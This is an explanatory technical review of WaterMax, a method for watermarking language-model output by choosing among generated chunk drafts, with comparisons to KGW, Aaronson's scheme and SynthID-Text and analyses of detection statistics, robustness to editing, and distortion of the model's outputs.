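# WaterMax: watermarking language-model text by selecting among generated chunks

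## How text watermarks work, and the schemes WaterMax is compared with

WaterMax watermarks text from large language models by hiding a statistical signal in it that anyone with the secret key can detect. Giboulot and Furon (2024) proposed leaving the model unchanged, having it generate several versions of each short stretch of text, and keeping the version that scores highest under the key. They claim that this watermark is easier to detect than its rivals, with almost no loss of text quality, but concede that it takes a lot of extra computation.

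The schemes WaterMax is compared with mark text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most of Giboulot and Furon's claims depend on a weakness that these schemes share.

### Keyed scores and p-values

A language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more. At each step it computes a number called the logit, l, for every token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities: p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i). The model draws the next token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model's entropy at a given step is low if one token holds nearly all the probability and high if many tokens are about equally likely. Operators can flatten or sharpen the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so no randomness remains.

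Text watermarks interfere with that draw. The text generator and the detector share a secret key. At each position, a hash function (a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input) combines the key with the last few tokens. The result seeds a pseudorandom number generator, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score u, and the text generator favours tokens with high scores. The hashing window, h, is the number of consecutive tokens that determine a score, including the current token. A long window makes repeated scores rare but makes the watermark fragile, because changing a single token alters the scores of up to h tokens.

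The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It recomputes each token's score, adds the scores up, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that unwatermarked text would reach a total at least that high. In text written without the key, the scores are random numbers with a known distribution, so the p-value can be calculated from a formula rather than estimated from samples of human prose. The operator flags a text when its p-value falls below a chosen threshold. That threshold is also the false-positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. Giboulot and Furon mostly set it at one in a million. They note that researchers have never reported error rates below one in a thousand for detectors that use no key and look only for statistical patterns in machine prose.

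### KGW: favouring green tokens

The best-known scheme, which later papers call KGW, comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Its scores are 1 or 0. Before each token, the hash randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The generator adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and samples as usual. Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^δ, about 7.4 at δ = 2.

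To test a text of T tokens, the detector counts the green ones. Unwatermarked text should contain about γT of them, and the distance from that figure in standard deviations is

z = (number of green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.5, a 100-token text without the watermark has 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A text with 65 green tokens therefore has z = 3. The chance of 65 or more green tokens without the watermark is about 0.0018, or one in 570, so a service that checked a million human essays at this threshold would wrongly flag about 1,800 of them. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the detector would need 74 green tokens, and the text with 65 would pass as unmarked.

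The arithmetic assumes that scores are independent, but they aren't when text repeats. If the hash of "Barack" makes "Obama" green, a human-written article about him gains the same point each time his full name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each distinct run of tokens only once.

A larger δ produces more green tokens and so a smaller p-value, but it also causes more errors where one next word has nearly all the probability and that word is red. Suppose "Obama" has probability 0.99 after "Barack", the key puts it on the red list, and the remaining 0.01 belongs to green tokens. The chance of a wrong continuation rises from 1% to about 7% at δ = 2, and to about 17% at δ = 3. In the limit of very large δ, the generator never picks a red token, so it cannot write "Barack Obama" when "Obama" is red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues started from that strict version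 and dropped it for this reason.

With a moderate δ, the scheme worked well on the small models of the time. In a test on 200-token continuations of news-like text, generated by OPT-1.3B with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, it detected 98.4% of the watermarked passages at a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Among the three-quarters of passages with the highest entropy, it detected all of them. The passages it missed were typically ones in which the model repeated memorised text.

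### Aaronson's scheme and what "distortion-free" means

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, described a different kind of watermark in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. It leaves the model's probabilities as they are and changes only where the randomness comes from. He gave the rule in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). Each possible next token i gets a keyed score u_i between 0 and 1, and the generator picks the token that maximises u_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the model's probability for it. A token with a small p_i has a large exponent, so it is picked only if its score is very close to 1.

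Choosing the token with the largest u^(1/p) preserves the model's probabilities. Maximising u^(1/p) is the same as minimising −ln(u)/p. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln(u)/p behaves like the waiting time of an alarm clock that rings at random at an average rate of p. With one clock per token, the chance that clock i rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are the model's probabilities and sum to 1, so token i is chosen with probability exactly p_i.

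The detector has no access to the prompt, so it cannot compute the p_i. It can still recompute each token's score u, and it sums ln(1/(1 − u)) over the text. Each token contributes 1 on average in unwatermarked text, but the watermark favors tokens with unusually high u, which raises the total.

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, gave the property its usual name and definition. A sampling rule is distortion-free if, for every distribution the model might produce and every token y, the probability of picking y, taken over the random key, equals the model's own probability for y. This definition averages over keys, but a real operator uses one key. Once the key and prompt are fixed, Aaronson's scheme is deterministic. The scores determine the first token, which helps determine the scores for the second, and so on, so a user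 who asks the same question twice gets the same answer. Aaronson suggested blending in some true randomness, which would weaken the signal.

Aaronson's rule shares this problem with a wider class of schemes. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) treat watermarking as an optimisation problem, in which the designer maximises the expected score subject to a limit on distortion. KGW is the solution when the limit applies to each key separately, and Aaronson's scheme is the solution when it applies only on average over keys. They prove that the best schemes of the averaged kind always yield one text per prompt. KGW avoids this because it still samples at random after adjusting the probabilities.

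Researchers disagree about whether Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free. Giboulot and Furon say it is. Kuditipudi and colleagues say it is not, because the same few preceding tokens always produce the same scores, so any phrase that recurs within a text is biased the same way each time. They found the effect plainly visible on prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) distinguish several strengths of the property, and each side is right about a different one. Aaronson's scheme satisfies the weakest, which covers one token at a time. It also satisfies a stronger one, which covers a whole text, if the generator switches the watermark off whenever a window of tokens repeats. The strongest covers many texts together.

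### Three further designs

Kuditipudi and colleagues replace hashing with a key that is a long list of random numbers. Each new token uses the next number on the list, regardless of the preceding words, so an edit does not spoil the scores of neighbouring tokens. The generator starts from a random point in the list, which restores some variety between answers. The detector looks for the best alignment between blocks of the text and stretches of the list, allowing for inserted and deleted words. On two models, they could detect 35-token texts at a p-value of 0.01 even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. The drawback is that the p-value comes from comparing the text with T freshly drawn lists, so it cannot fall below 1/(T + 1). A false-positive rate of one in a million would take about a million comparisons for each text.

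Undetectability is a stricter goal than distortion-freeness. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines it to mean that, without the key, no efficient procedure can tell the marked model from the original, even after many queries of the attacker's choosing. The paper's generator first samples normally and tracks how improbable its output has been. Once enough randomness has accumulated, it uses that output as the seed for a keyed function that chooses the tokens after it. The scheme is fragile because, as Kuditipudi and colleagues point out, replacing any one token in a block wipes out the signal in the next block.

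SynthID-Text, by Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, picks each token by a knockout tournament. The generator draws 2^m candidate tokens from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off at random. In each round, a new keyed function gives every token a score of 0 or 1. The token with the higher score wins its pair, and a coin flip settles ties. After m rounds, one token is left. The detector averages these scores over the text. One round changes a token's probability from p to p(1 + g − G), where g is the token's own score and G is the total probability of all tokens that scored 1. Over random keys, g and G both average one half, so the token's probability is still p on average. The usual setting is m = 30. Running the tournament directly would then take about a billion candidates, but software can apply the formula round by round instead.

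Google has put SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbot, after a trial on about 20 million responses in which user ratings showed no significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the same scheme, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the company's current models among those that carry the watermark. OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's method, partly for fear of losing customers who dislike watermarks, as Aaronson recounts in *Theory and AI Alignment*. European Union law now requires providers to mark generated text in machine-readable form, since 2 August 2026 for new systems and since 2 December 2026 for older ones, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

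### The entropy limit

All of these schemes rely on the model's uncertainty, so they cannot watermark text where the model has none. Aaronson's example on AXRP is a request for the first 200 prime numbers. Anthropic's is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can correctly follow "Principia". Most computer code is nearly as predictable.

A simple case shows how fast the signal fades. If a certain number of continuations are equally likely at each step and all others are impossible, the expected score of the next token is easy to calculate.

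| Equally likely continuations | KGW (γ = 0.5, δ = 2): chance of a green token | Aaronson's scheme: average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 69% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 86% | 2.93 |

The first row shows what unwatermarked text would give. An average KGW text crosses the one-in-a-million threshold after about 45 tokens with ten options per step, and after about 155 with two. Aaronson proved a general version of this relationship for his own scheme. The number of tokens the detector needs grows with 1/(average entropy)², so halving the entropy quadruples the length. The false-positive rate matters much less, because the length grows only with the logarithm of its inverse. Lowering the rate from one in a hundred to one in a million triples the length.

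The limit has become more important as models have improved. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have less entropy in their next-token distributions, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. An operator could raise the temperature to restore the entropy, but this also makes the text worse.

The operator of a token-level scheme therefore has few ways to strengthen the watermark. Raising δ in KGW strengthens it but lowers text quality. Aaronson's scheme preserves quality on average, but it has no comparable parameter, so the entropy of the text determines how strong the signal can be. Gloaguen and colleagues show that his sampling rule is already the most powerful distortion-free one for his type of score and a detector that sums scores.

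Giboulot and Furon's WaterMax uses more computation to strengthen the watermark. The operator has the model generate more alternatives to choose from, each of them ordinary output at the ordinary temperature. Because the choice is between whole chunks of text, small uncertainties about many tokens add up before the key is used. Giboulot and Furon do not claim to have removed the entropy limit. For some prompts a model writes nearly the same thing every time, which leaves the operator little to choose between.

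## Choosing among drafts and detecting the result

Giboulot and Furon start with a simple version of WaterMax that is far too slow to use. The model writes n complete texts for the same prompt, sampling each in the ordinary way without the secret key, so each is statistically the same as unwatermarked text. The generator then computes each text's p-value under the key and outputs the text with the lowest one.

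This makes detectability easy to calculate. The p-value of an unwatermarked text is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below the detector's threshold with probability P_FA, the false-positive rate. The output escapes detection only if all n texts miss the threshold. If their p-values are independent, that happens with probability (1 − P_FA)^n, and detectability is

P_D = 1 − (1 − P_FA)^n.

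In effect, the generator relies on the model producing a false positive by chance. At a false-positive rate of one in a hundred, 69 texts give a 50% chance of at least one false positive. At a rate of one in a million, the same chance requires about 693,000 texts, and a detectability of 96% requires about 3.2 million.

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the text or the kind of score, so in theory even a very short text can carry the watermark if the model can write enough different versions of it.

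### Choosing chunk by chunk

The practical version of WaterMax divides the text into N chunks of ℓ tokens and chooses after each one:

1. For every partial text kept from the previous round, the model writes n drafts of the next chunk. In the first round it has only the prompt to continue.
2. The generator attaches each draft to its partial text and computes the total score.
3. It keeps the m continuations with the highest totals and drops the rest.
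4. After N rounds, it outputs the text with the highest total.

All continuations in a round have the same length, so the highest total is also the lowest p-value.

Any keyed score that yields a p-value would work, including those of KGW and Aaronson's scheme. Giboulot and Furon draw each token's score from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum s of L such scores is also normal, with standard deviation √L, so the p-value is Φ(−s/√L), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. KGW's scores are whole-number counts, so its p-values can take only certain values and fit the theory less neatly.

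The generator keeps only the m best candidates after each round. If it kept them all, 15 drafts in each of nine rounds would produce 15⁹ texts, or about 38 billion. Dropping candidates can lose the best complete text, since one that is behind after three rounds might have led to it. Giboulot and Furon nevertheless use m = 1, where the generator adds the best draft to the text and never reconsiders. It can then send each chunk to the user immediately, whereas with a larger m the user would have to wait until all the candidates were complete. The formulas below are for m = 1.

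A single choice among 15 drafts gives only weak evidence of a watermark. The lowest of 15 p-values is 1/16 on average, and one in every 16 unwatermarked chunks has a p-value that low. But the probability of nine such chunks in a row in unwatermarked text is about one in 69 billion. Adding up the scores also strengthens the evidence, because each round raises the total by the same amount on average. The signal therefore grows in proportion to N, while the random spread of an unwatermarked total grows only in proportion to √N.

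Writing n drafts of every chunk takes n × L tokens for a text of L tokens, regardless of the number of chunks. In Giboulot and Furon's example, a text of 512 tokens is split into N = 9 chunks of about 57 tokens each, with n = 15 drafts per chunk. The model writes 135 chunk drafts, equal in length to 15 full texts, and detectability is 0.96 at a false-positive rate of one in a million. Choosing among whole texts would take 3.2 million drafts to get the same result.

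Chunks cannot shrink indefinitely, however, because shorter drafts are more often identical. With chunks of one token, WaterMax would choose among sampled tokens, much as SynthID-Text does in its tournament, and would be subject to the same entropy limit.

### The optimal detector

The figure of 0.96 belongs to a detector that knows where each chunk begins and ends. It computes a separate p-value p_i for each chunk and adds them up as

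Λ = −Σ log(1 − p_i).

A chunk with a low p-value adds almost nothing to this sum, so small values of Λ indicate a watermark. In unwatermarked text each chunk adds 1 on average, and in watermarked text it adds 1/n. Giboulot and Furon show that Λ follows a gamma distribution with shape N in both cases. Its scale is 1 without the watermark and 1/n with it. If G(x; N, θ) is the probability that a gamma variable with shape N and scale θ falls below x, and the detector flags texts with Λ below τ, then

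P_FA = G(τ; N, 1) and P_D = G(τ; N, 1/n).

In the nine-chunk example, Λ averages 9 for unwatermarked text and 0.6 for watermarked text. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, the threshold is about 0.99, and 96% of watermarked texts fall below it.

Giboulot and Furon call this detector optimal because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test of the same chunk p-values detects more watermarked texts at the same false-positive rate. The threshold depends only on N, not on the number of drafts n, so an operator could vary n with server load without changing the detector.

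A single chunk with a high p-value can make this detector miss the watermark. A chunk with a p-value of 0.63 adds 0.99 to Λ, which uses up the whole allowance in the example. If someone completely rewrites one chunk, its new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 37% chance that this chunk alone hides the watermark. Inserting or deleting words also shifts all the later chunk boundaries, so the detector computes p-values for the wrong stretches of text.

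### The robust detector

Giboulot and Furon's other detector adds up the scores of all L tokens without dividing them into chunks. It doesn't require n, N or the chunk boundaries. It flags a text when the total exceeds −Φ⁻¹(P_FA) × √L, which is 4.75 × √L at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

How often a watermarked text gets that far depends on how much the best of n drafts gains over an average one. Measured in standard deviations of a single draft's score, the best of n normal variables has a mean e(n) and a variance v(n), which Giboulot and Furon compute numerically. For n = 10, e is 1.54 and v is 0.34. When N is large enough for the total to be roughly normal, detectability is

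P_D ≈ Φ( (Φ⁻¹(P_FA) + √N · e(n)) / √v(n) ).

Take a text of 256 tokens in 16 chunks, with ten drafts of each chunk. The score of one 16-token draft has a standard deviation of 4, so the best of ten averages about 6.2, and 16 of these make a total of about 99. Unwatermarked texts have a mean total of 0 and a standard deviation of 16, which puts the threshold at 76. Watermarked totals vary less, with a standard deviation of about 9.3, so the average watermarked text clears the threshold by 2.4 standard deviations. The formula gives

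Φ( (−4.75 + 4 × 1.54) / √0.34 ) = Φ(2.41) ≈ 0.99.

Dividing the same text into only nine chunks would lower detectability to about 0.41, although the model would write just as many tokens. Halving the drafts to five per chunk, with 16 chunks, would lower it to about 0.43. Adding drafts has diminishing returns because e(n) grows only with the square root of log n.

Giboulot and Furon describe the robust detector as slightly less powerful than the optimal one on unedited text. That is fair for this example, where the optimal detector would find more than 99.9% of watermarked texts, but the gap is wider when there are few chunks. With nine chunks and 15 drafts, the robust detector would find about 80% of watermarked texts and the optimal one 96%.

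### Edited text

Editing replaces some of the selected scores with fresh random ones. If a share α of the scores survives, the signal shrinks to α times its former size and the total becomes more variable. Giboulot and Furon's formula for the robust detector becomes

P_D ≈ Φ( (Φ⁻¹(P_FA) + α√N · e(n)) / √(1 + α²(v(n) − 1)) ).

With α = 1, this is the formula for unedited text. It doesn't matter which scores survive, because the generator selected each chunk for its total score, and in the model behind the formula every token contributes equally to that total on average.

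With a hashing window of h tokens, changing one token spoils its own score and those of the next h − 1 tokens. Giboulot and Furon recommend h = 6. The table applies their formula to 16 chunks with ten drafts each, at a false-positive rate of one in a million, for changes far enough apart that their windows do not overlap.

| Scores lost | Tokens changed (h = 6) | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 |
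| 10% | 1 in 60 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 1 in 30 | 0.59 |
| 30% | 1 in 20 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 1 in 12 | 0.03 |

Thirteen well-spaced word changes in a 256-token text are therefore enough to hide the watermark more than half the time. Changes close together do less harm, because two neighbouring ones spoil seven scores instead of twelve. A shorter window would also help. With h = 4, changing one token in 20 spoils 20% of the scores and leaves detectability at 0.59.

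Detectability falls steeply under editing because the false-positive rate is strict. An unedited text of this kind averages 6.2 standard deviations above the unwatermarked mean, and the threshold is 4.75, so the average text drops below it once editing has removed about 23% of the scores. Giboulot and Furon say that detectability "decreases smoothly", which is true compared with the optimal detector.

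### Repeated phrases and false positives

All of these false-positive rates assume that token scores are independent. Repeated phrases break this assumption, as "Barack Obama" did for KGW. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran KGW's detector on an unwatermarked text about a genus of insects, much of it repeated list formatting. They got a p-value of 10⁻²¹, which would be near-certain proof of a watermark if taken at face value.

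They then tried two remedies. In the first, the detector skips a token if it has already seen the preceding tokens in its window. In the second, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already recommended, it skips the token only if it has seen those tokens and the current one together. The second remedy keeps more scores and so detects more watermarked text. On 100,000 Wikipedia texts, each tested with ten keys, it brought the measured false-positive rates into line with theory wherever the score depended on at least one preceding token.

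Giboulot and Furon adopt this rule and apply it during generation as well, which the earlier paper did not do. Otherwise the generator might choose a draft because it repeats a high-scoring phrase, even though the detector would not count the repetition.

A long window reduces repetition but does not eliminate it. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes among its literary examples Mark Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar*, which repeats phrases of seven and nine tokens. A nine-token phrase contains four complete six-token windows, so without the rule each repetition would count four scores again. Cai and colleagues also give the rule a theoretical basis by proving that, for Aaronson's scheme, the detector with the best worst-case performance discards repeated scores, where such a detector exists. Their proof does not cover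 WaterMax, but the argument about false positives still applies because it concerns only unwatermarked text. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a watermark that scores bytes. If the detector counts each distinct input once, the scores of a text written independently of the key are independent, and the false-positive rate is exact for texts of any length.

To check the rule, Giboulot and Furon ran the optimal detector on 100,000 Wikipedia entries from 2018, cut to 256 tokens, with ten different keys. The measured false-positive rates matched the theoretical ones at window sizes of 4, 8 and 12. This is good evidence for rates down to about one in 100,000, at which a million tests should produce ten false positives. Most of the paper's comparisons use a rate of one in a million, at which the same tests should produce only one. That is too few to confirm the rate,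 so the support for it comes from the theory.

Pooling ten keys could also hide a bad one. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, warn that removing repeats within a text may not be enough, because some phrases are common across the whole language. If a key gives high scores to many of these phrases, ordinary texts will tend to score high under it. They therefore tested 50 keys on unwatermarked text and kept the one whose p-values were closest to uniform. With 100 texts per key, the average p-value varied between keys with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. Chance alone would produce 0.029, so any bias was small on average. The average is a poor guide to p-values near one in a million, however, so an operator would do well to check its own key on a large collection of human writing before accusing anyone.

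### Independent drafts

The detectability formulas for whole texts, both detectors and edited text also assume that the drafts of a chunk have independent scores. The false-positive rates do not need this assumption, because unwatermarked text is not chosen from among drafts. If the drafts resemble each other, the detectors miss more watermarked texts but do not flag more human-written ones.

Real drafts overlap. A model asked "Who are you?" will begin most of its answers with "I am", and those tokens get the same scores in every draft that opens that way. Only the tokens that differ help the generator choose between drafts. If half of the scores in each chunk were identical across all ten drafts, the robust detector in the 256-token example would find about 31% of the texts instead of 99%.

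A long hashing window can make up for some of the overlap between drafts. If two drafts use the same phrase after different words, at least part of the phrase gets different scores. Giboulot and Furon considered hashing the whole draft, so that a single different token would change every score, but then a single edit would also destroy every score in the chunk. Even a six-token window is less effective at the start of a chunk, because the windows of the first five tokens include tokens from the previous chunk, which are the same for all drafts. In a 16-token chunk, that affects nearly a third of the tokens.

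In tests with eight drafts of each of 16 chunks, Giboulot and Furon found that h = 2 gave a weak watermark. Detectability close to 1 required at least h = 4, and the scores closely followed the theoretical distribution only at h = 6. Even at h = 6, they had to make the drafts begin differently, which interferes with the model's sampling.

The formulas can fail badly under other conditions. In their 2025 experiments, Fernandez and colleagues used WaterMax to rephrase passages of about 200 tokens from Dickens, with four or eight drafts of chunks that were 4, 8 or 16 tokens long. For eight drafts of eight-token chunks, the robust formula predicts a typical p-value below one in a trillion, but they found the watermark only weakly detectable at every setting they tried, which surprised them. Overlap between drafts is a likely cause. A model that has to preserve a sentence's meaning and style has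 few ways to write its next eight tokens, and each score in these tests depended on only three tokens, including the current one.

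## Whether selection changes the text

WaterMax generates each draft by plain sampling from the model, but choosing among the drafts can make some outputs more common than they would be under the model alone. Giboulot and Furon calculate the size of this effect in an appendix, averaging over all secret keys, and conclude that WaterMax is exactly distortion-free with two drafts per chunk and "almost distortion-free" with more.

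### Duplicate drafts

In the WaterMax analysis, the distortion comes from identical drafts. Two copies of a chunk contain the same tokens, so they have the same score and together get only one chance to win. Suppose two of three drafts read A and the third reads B. Picking a draft at random would yield A two times in three, which would preserve the model's probabilities. WaterMax instead compares one score for A with one for B, so each wins for half of all keys.

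The problem cannot arise with two drafts. If they are identical, the choice makes no difference, and if they differ, each has an even chance of being chosen.

With more than two, likely chunks lose out. Take a model with only two possible next chunks, of probability 0.9 and 0.1. WaterMax outputs the likelier one whenever all n drafts agree on it, and half the time when both chunks appear. Its probability is therefore

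0.9ⁿ + ½(1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ),

which is 0.9 for two drafts, 0.864 for three and about 0.67 for ten. At ten drafts, the unlikely chunk appears 33% of the time instead of 10%.

Giboulot and Furon reply that such lopsided choices never happen in practice, because a chunk is a long run of tokens and any particular run is very improbable. If no two drafts are the same, each of the n drafts is selected for 1/n of the keys, as in a random pick. The argument requires every possible chunk to be improbable. Their upper bound on the output probability of a chunk with model probability p is ½(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ + pⁿ). For small p this is about np/2, or about five times p with ten drafts. A chunk of probability 0.001 appears about five times as often as it should if the only other possible chunk has probability 0.999.

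The paper's entropy measurements suggest that duplicate drafts are rare for some models and common for others. Llama-2-7b-chat had an average entropy of about 0.25 per token, or 4 over a 16-token chunk. This is roughly equivalent to choosing among e⁴ ≈ 55 equally likely chunks. Ten drafts would then contain 0.8 identical pairs on average, and more if some chunks are more likely than others. Llama-3-8b-Instruct, at 0.45 per token, would be choosing among about 1,300 chunks, and only about one in 30 sets of ten drafts would contain a duplicate.

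Drafts that are similar but not identical also cause distortion, because selection slightly favours the unusual draft. The appendix leaves this out. It assumes that distinct drafts are equally likely to be selected, but two drafts with many tokens in common tend to score high or low together. If two of three drafts share half of their token scores and the third shares none, the third is selected for about 38% of keys instead of 33%.

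This matters most for short or nearly deterministic answers. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) lists code, structured output and short factual answers as examples. In these cases, a distortion-free scheme loses its signal but keeps the model's probabilities, while WaterMax with plain sampling can change the answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and the whole answer fits in one chunk, choosing among ten drafts lowers its accuracy to 67% on average over keys.

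### Weighting drafts by how often they occur

A small change to the selection rule removes the error caused by duplicate drafts. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024), from Google DeepMind, proposes a scheme that closely resembles WaterMax but counts how often each distinct draft occurs. The generator converts each distinct draft's total score into a number u that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It then raises u to the power n/c, where c is the number of times that draft occurred among the n drafts, and outputs the draft with the largest result.

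This rule is Aaronson's, with whole drafts in place of tokens and the observed share c/n in place of the model's probability. By the same alarm-clock argument, a draft with share c/n is selected with probability c/n. In the example with two copies of A and one of B, the exponents are 3/2 and 3, and A is selected two times in three. A chunk of probability p makes up a share p of the drafts on average, so its output probability is also p. For the chunks of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the rule restores those probabilities at any number of drafts.

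The proof assumes that the u values of different drafts are independent. To make this closer to true, the generator looks for runs of tokens that occur in several drafts and lets only one of those drafts, chosen at random, keep the run's score. The proof still assumes that the distinct runs are independent, given the counts. Bahri and Wieting say that this assumption can be reasonable or "blatantly violated", depending on the text.

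A test on 20 prompts compared the u values with a uniform distribution. For one-token drafts, the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions was 0.092 with a hashing window of one token and 0.012 with a window of four. Both gaps were too large to be due to chance, though the second is small. For ten-token drafts with a window of four, the gap was 0.010, which could be due to chance. A long window therefore limits how much selection changes the text, as well as protecting the watermark signal.

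Bahri and Wieting criticise WaterMax for not being distortion-free. Giboulot and Furon concede in their appendix that this is true when there are more than two drafts. *TextSeal*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Sander, Chang and colleagues, still lists WaterMax among the methods that preserve the model's probabilities.

Their other criticism, that the theory of WaterMax omits the effect of entropy on detectability, is also fair. The detection formulas include the number of drafts, the number of chunks and the share of scores that survive editing, but not entropy, so they predict the same result for a short story and a list of prime numbers. Giboulot and Furon discuss prompts that produce similar drafts, but treat them as a departure from the theory. Bahri and Wieting's own guarantee weakens as entropy falls, although it covers only one-token drafts.

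### Reusing one key

Averages over keys are a poor guide to the output of an operator who uses the same key for every text. In the two-chunk example, half of all keys give the unlikely chunk the higher score. Under those keys, WaterMax outputs it whenever it is among the ten drafts, which happens 65% of the time. Under the other keys, WaterMax almost never outputs it. The 67% figure for the likelier chunk is the average of these two cases. With a single fixed key, everyone who asks the question in the same words gets the same bias.

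When every possible chunk is improbable, the key in effect determines a ranking of all possible continuations. With ten drafts, the top-ranked chunk is ten times as likely to appear as it would be under the model alone, and a chunk in the middle of the ranking is about one-fiftieth as likely as it would be under the model alone.

Research on a common alignment technique gives a measure of the total shift. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward function picks the best. WaterMax under one key does the same thing chunk by chunk, with the secret score as the reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, study its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model. This is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much selection has raised the output's probability. They prove that it is at most

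log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable, but can be far too high otherwise. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact.

For ten drafts the bound is 1.40 nats (units of natural logarithm), or a typical fourfold increase in probability. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the bounds for successive chunks add up, so the bound for a text of 16 chunks is 22.4 nats. Their proofs assume independent drafts, which WaterMax produces when it uses plain sampling.

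Any watermark that works must shift the distribution in this way. For a detector to catch 99% of watermarked texts while flagging only one in a million of the same model's unwatermarked texts, the two distributions must diverge by at least 13.6 nats under the key in use. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, prove that a scheme that preserved the model's probabilities across many texts, despite repeated keys, would carry no signal. They add that an endless supply of fresh keys would not solve the problem, because the detector would have to try every key, and each trial is another chance of a false positive.

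Bahri and Wieting's correction has the same limit. In one of their examples, a model has two equally likely outputs and the generator draws very many drafts. Both outputs then occur about equally often among the drafts, and the key selects the same one every time.

A large shift need not make any single text worse, since the scores are random numbers unrelated to quality. A more likely effect is less variety between answers to the same prompt. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) measured this for images, using the count-weighted rule with fixed keys. It compared 10,000 watermarked images with 10,000 unwatermarked ones by a standard distance between image collections. The distance was 2% larger than between two unwatermarked collections when the generator chose among 8 candidates, and 12% larger when it chose among 32. Variety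 among images for the same prompt fell by about 1% or less. These changes are small, but the generator made only one choice per image, whereas WaterMax makes 16 in a text of 256 tokens.

Bahri and Wieting's watermark is distortion-free in theory, but it lost some measured quality when tested on generated text with fixed keys. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct with the same model's greedy output, in which every token is the most probable one. Ordinary sampling won 49.6% of the comparisons. The watermark, with 32 drafts per choice, won 47.3% when drafts were 50 tokens long and 43.0% when they were ten tokens long. With more than 5,000 prompts, chance would move these figures by about 0.7 points. WaterMax's recommended chunks are 16 tokens long, which is closer to the shorter drafts.

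### Beam search and draft diversity

Similar drafts can weaken the watermark, so Giboulot and Furon produce the first b tokens of each draft by beam search, which extends several candidate beginnings in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The search returns n different beginnings, and the model samples the rest of each draft as usual. They recommend b = 6, with ten drafts and 16 chunks.

The abstract's claim that WaterMax leaves the model's "sampling technique" unmodified is true only at b = 0. Other settings use beam search, which the paper describes as "modifying the sampling procedure" in the section that introduces it. At the recommended setting, beam search produces 6 of every 16 tokens.

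The appendix on distortion does not settle how much this matters. It models the distinct drafts as random draws without replacement and finds that output probabilities again approach the model's when all chunks are improbable. But beam search is deterministic, so it always returns the same ten beginnings for a given context, and each is selected with about a tenth of the keys. A beginning with a model probability of 0.5 would appear only about 10% of the time, and one outside the top ten would never appear. Neither averaging over keys nor weighting by counts would correct this. Bahri and Wieting note that beam search would also break the distortion-free property of their scheme.

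Giboulot and Furon compared values of b in the same tests that led them to a six-token hashing window, using 296 texts from Llama-3-8b-Instruct with eight drafts per chunk. Raising b from 0 to 6 gave the best trade-off, making the watermark much easier to detect with almost no loss in measured quality. Values from 1 to 5 raised detectability further but harmed the text significantly. At b = 1, the eight drafts must start with eight different tokens, and if only two or three are plausible, the rest come from the tail of the distribution. At b = 6, there is room for eight reasonable beginnings. Giboulot and Furon suggest b = 4 if a small loss in quality is acceptable and b = 6 otherwise.

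### Measuring quality

Giboulot and Furon tried five kinds of quality measure and kept the two that changed consistently with watermark strength. The first, relative perplexity, uses the small model OPT-2.7B to measure how predictable the text is. The second, ROUGE-L, measures how much of a reference text's word sequence reappears in the text being evaluated.

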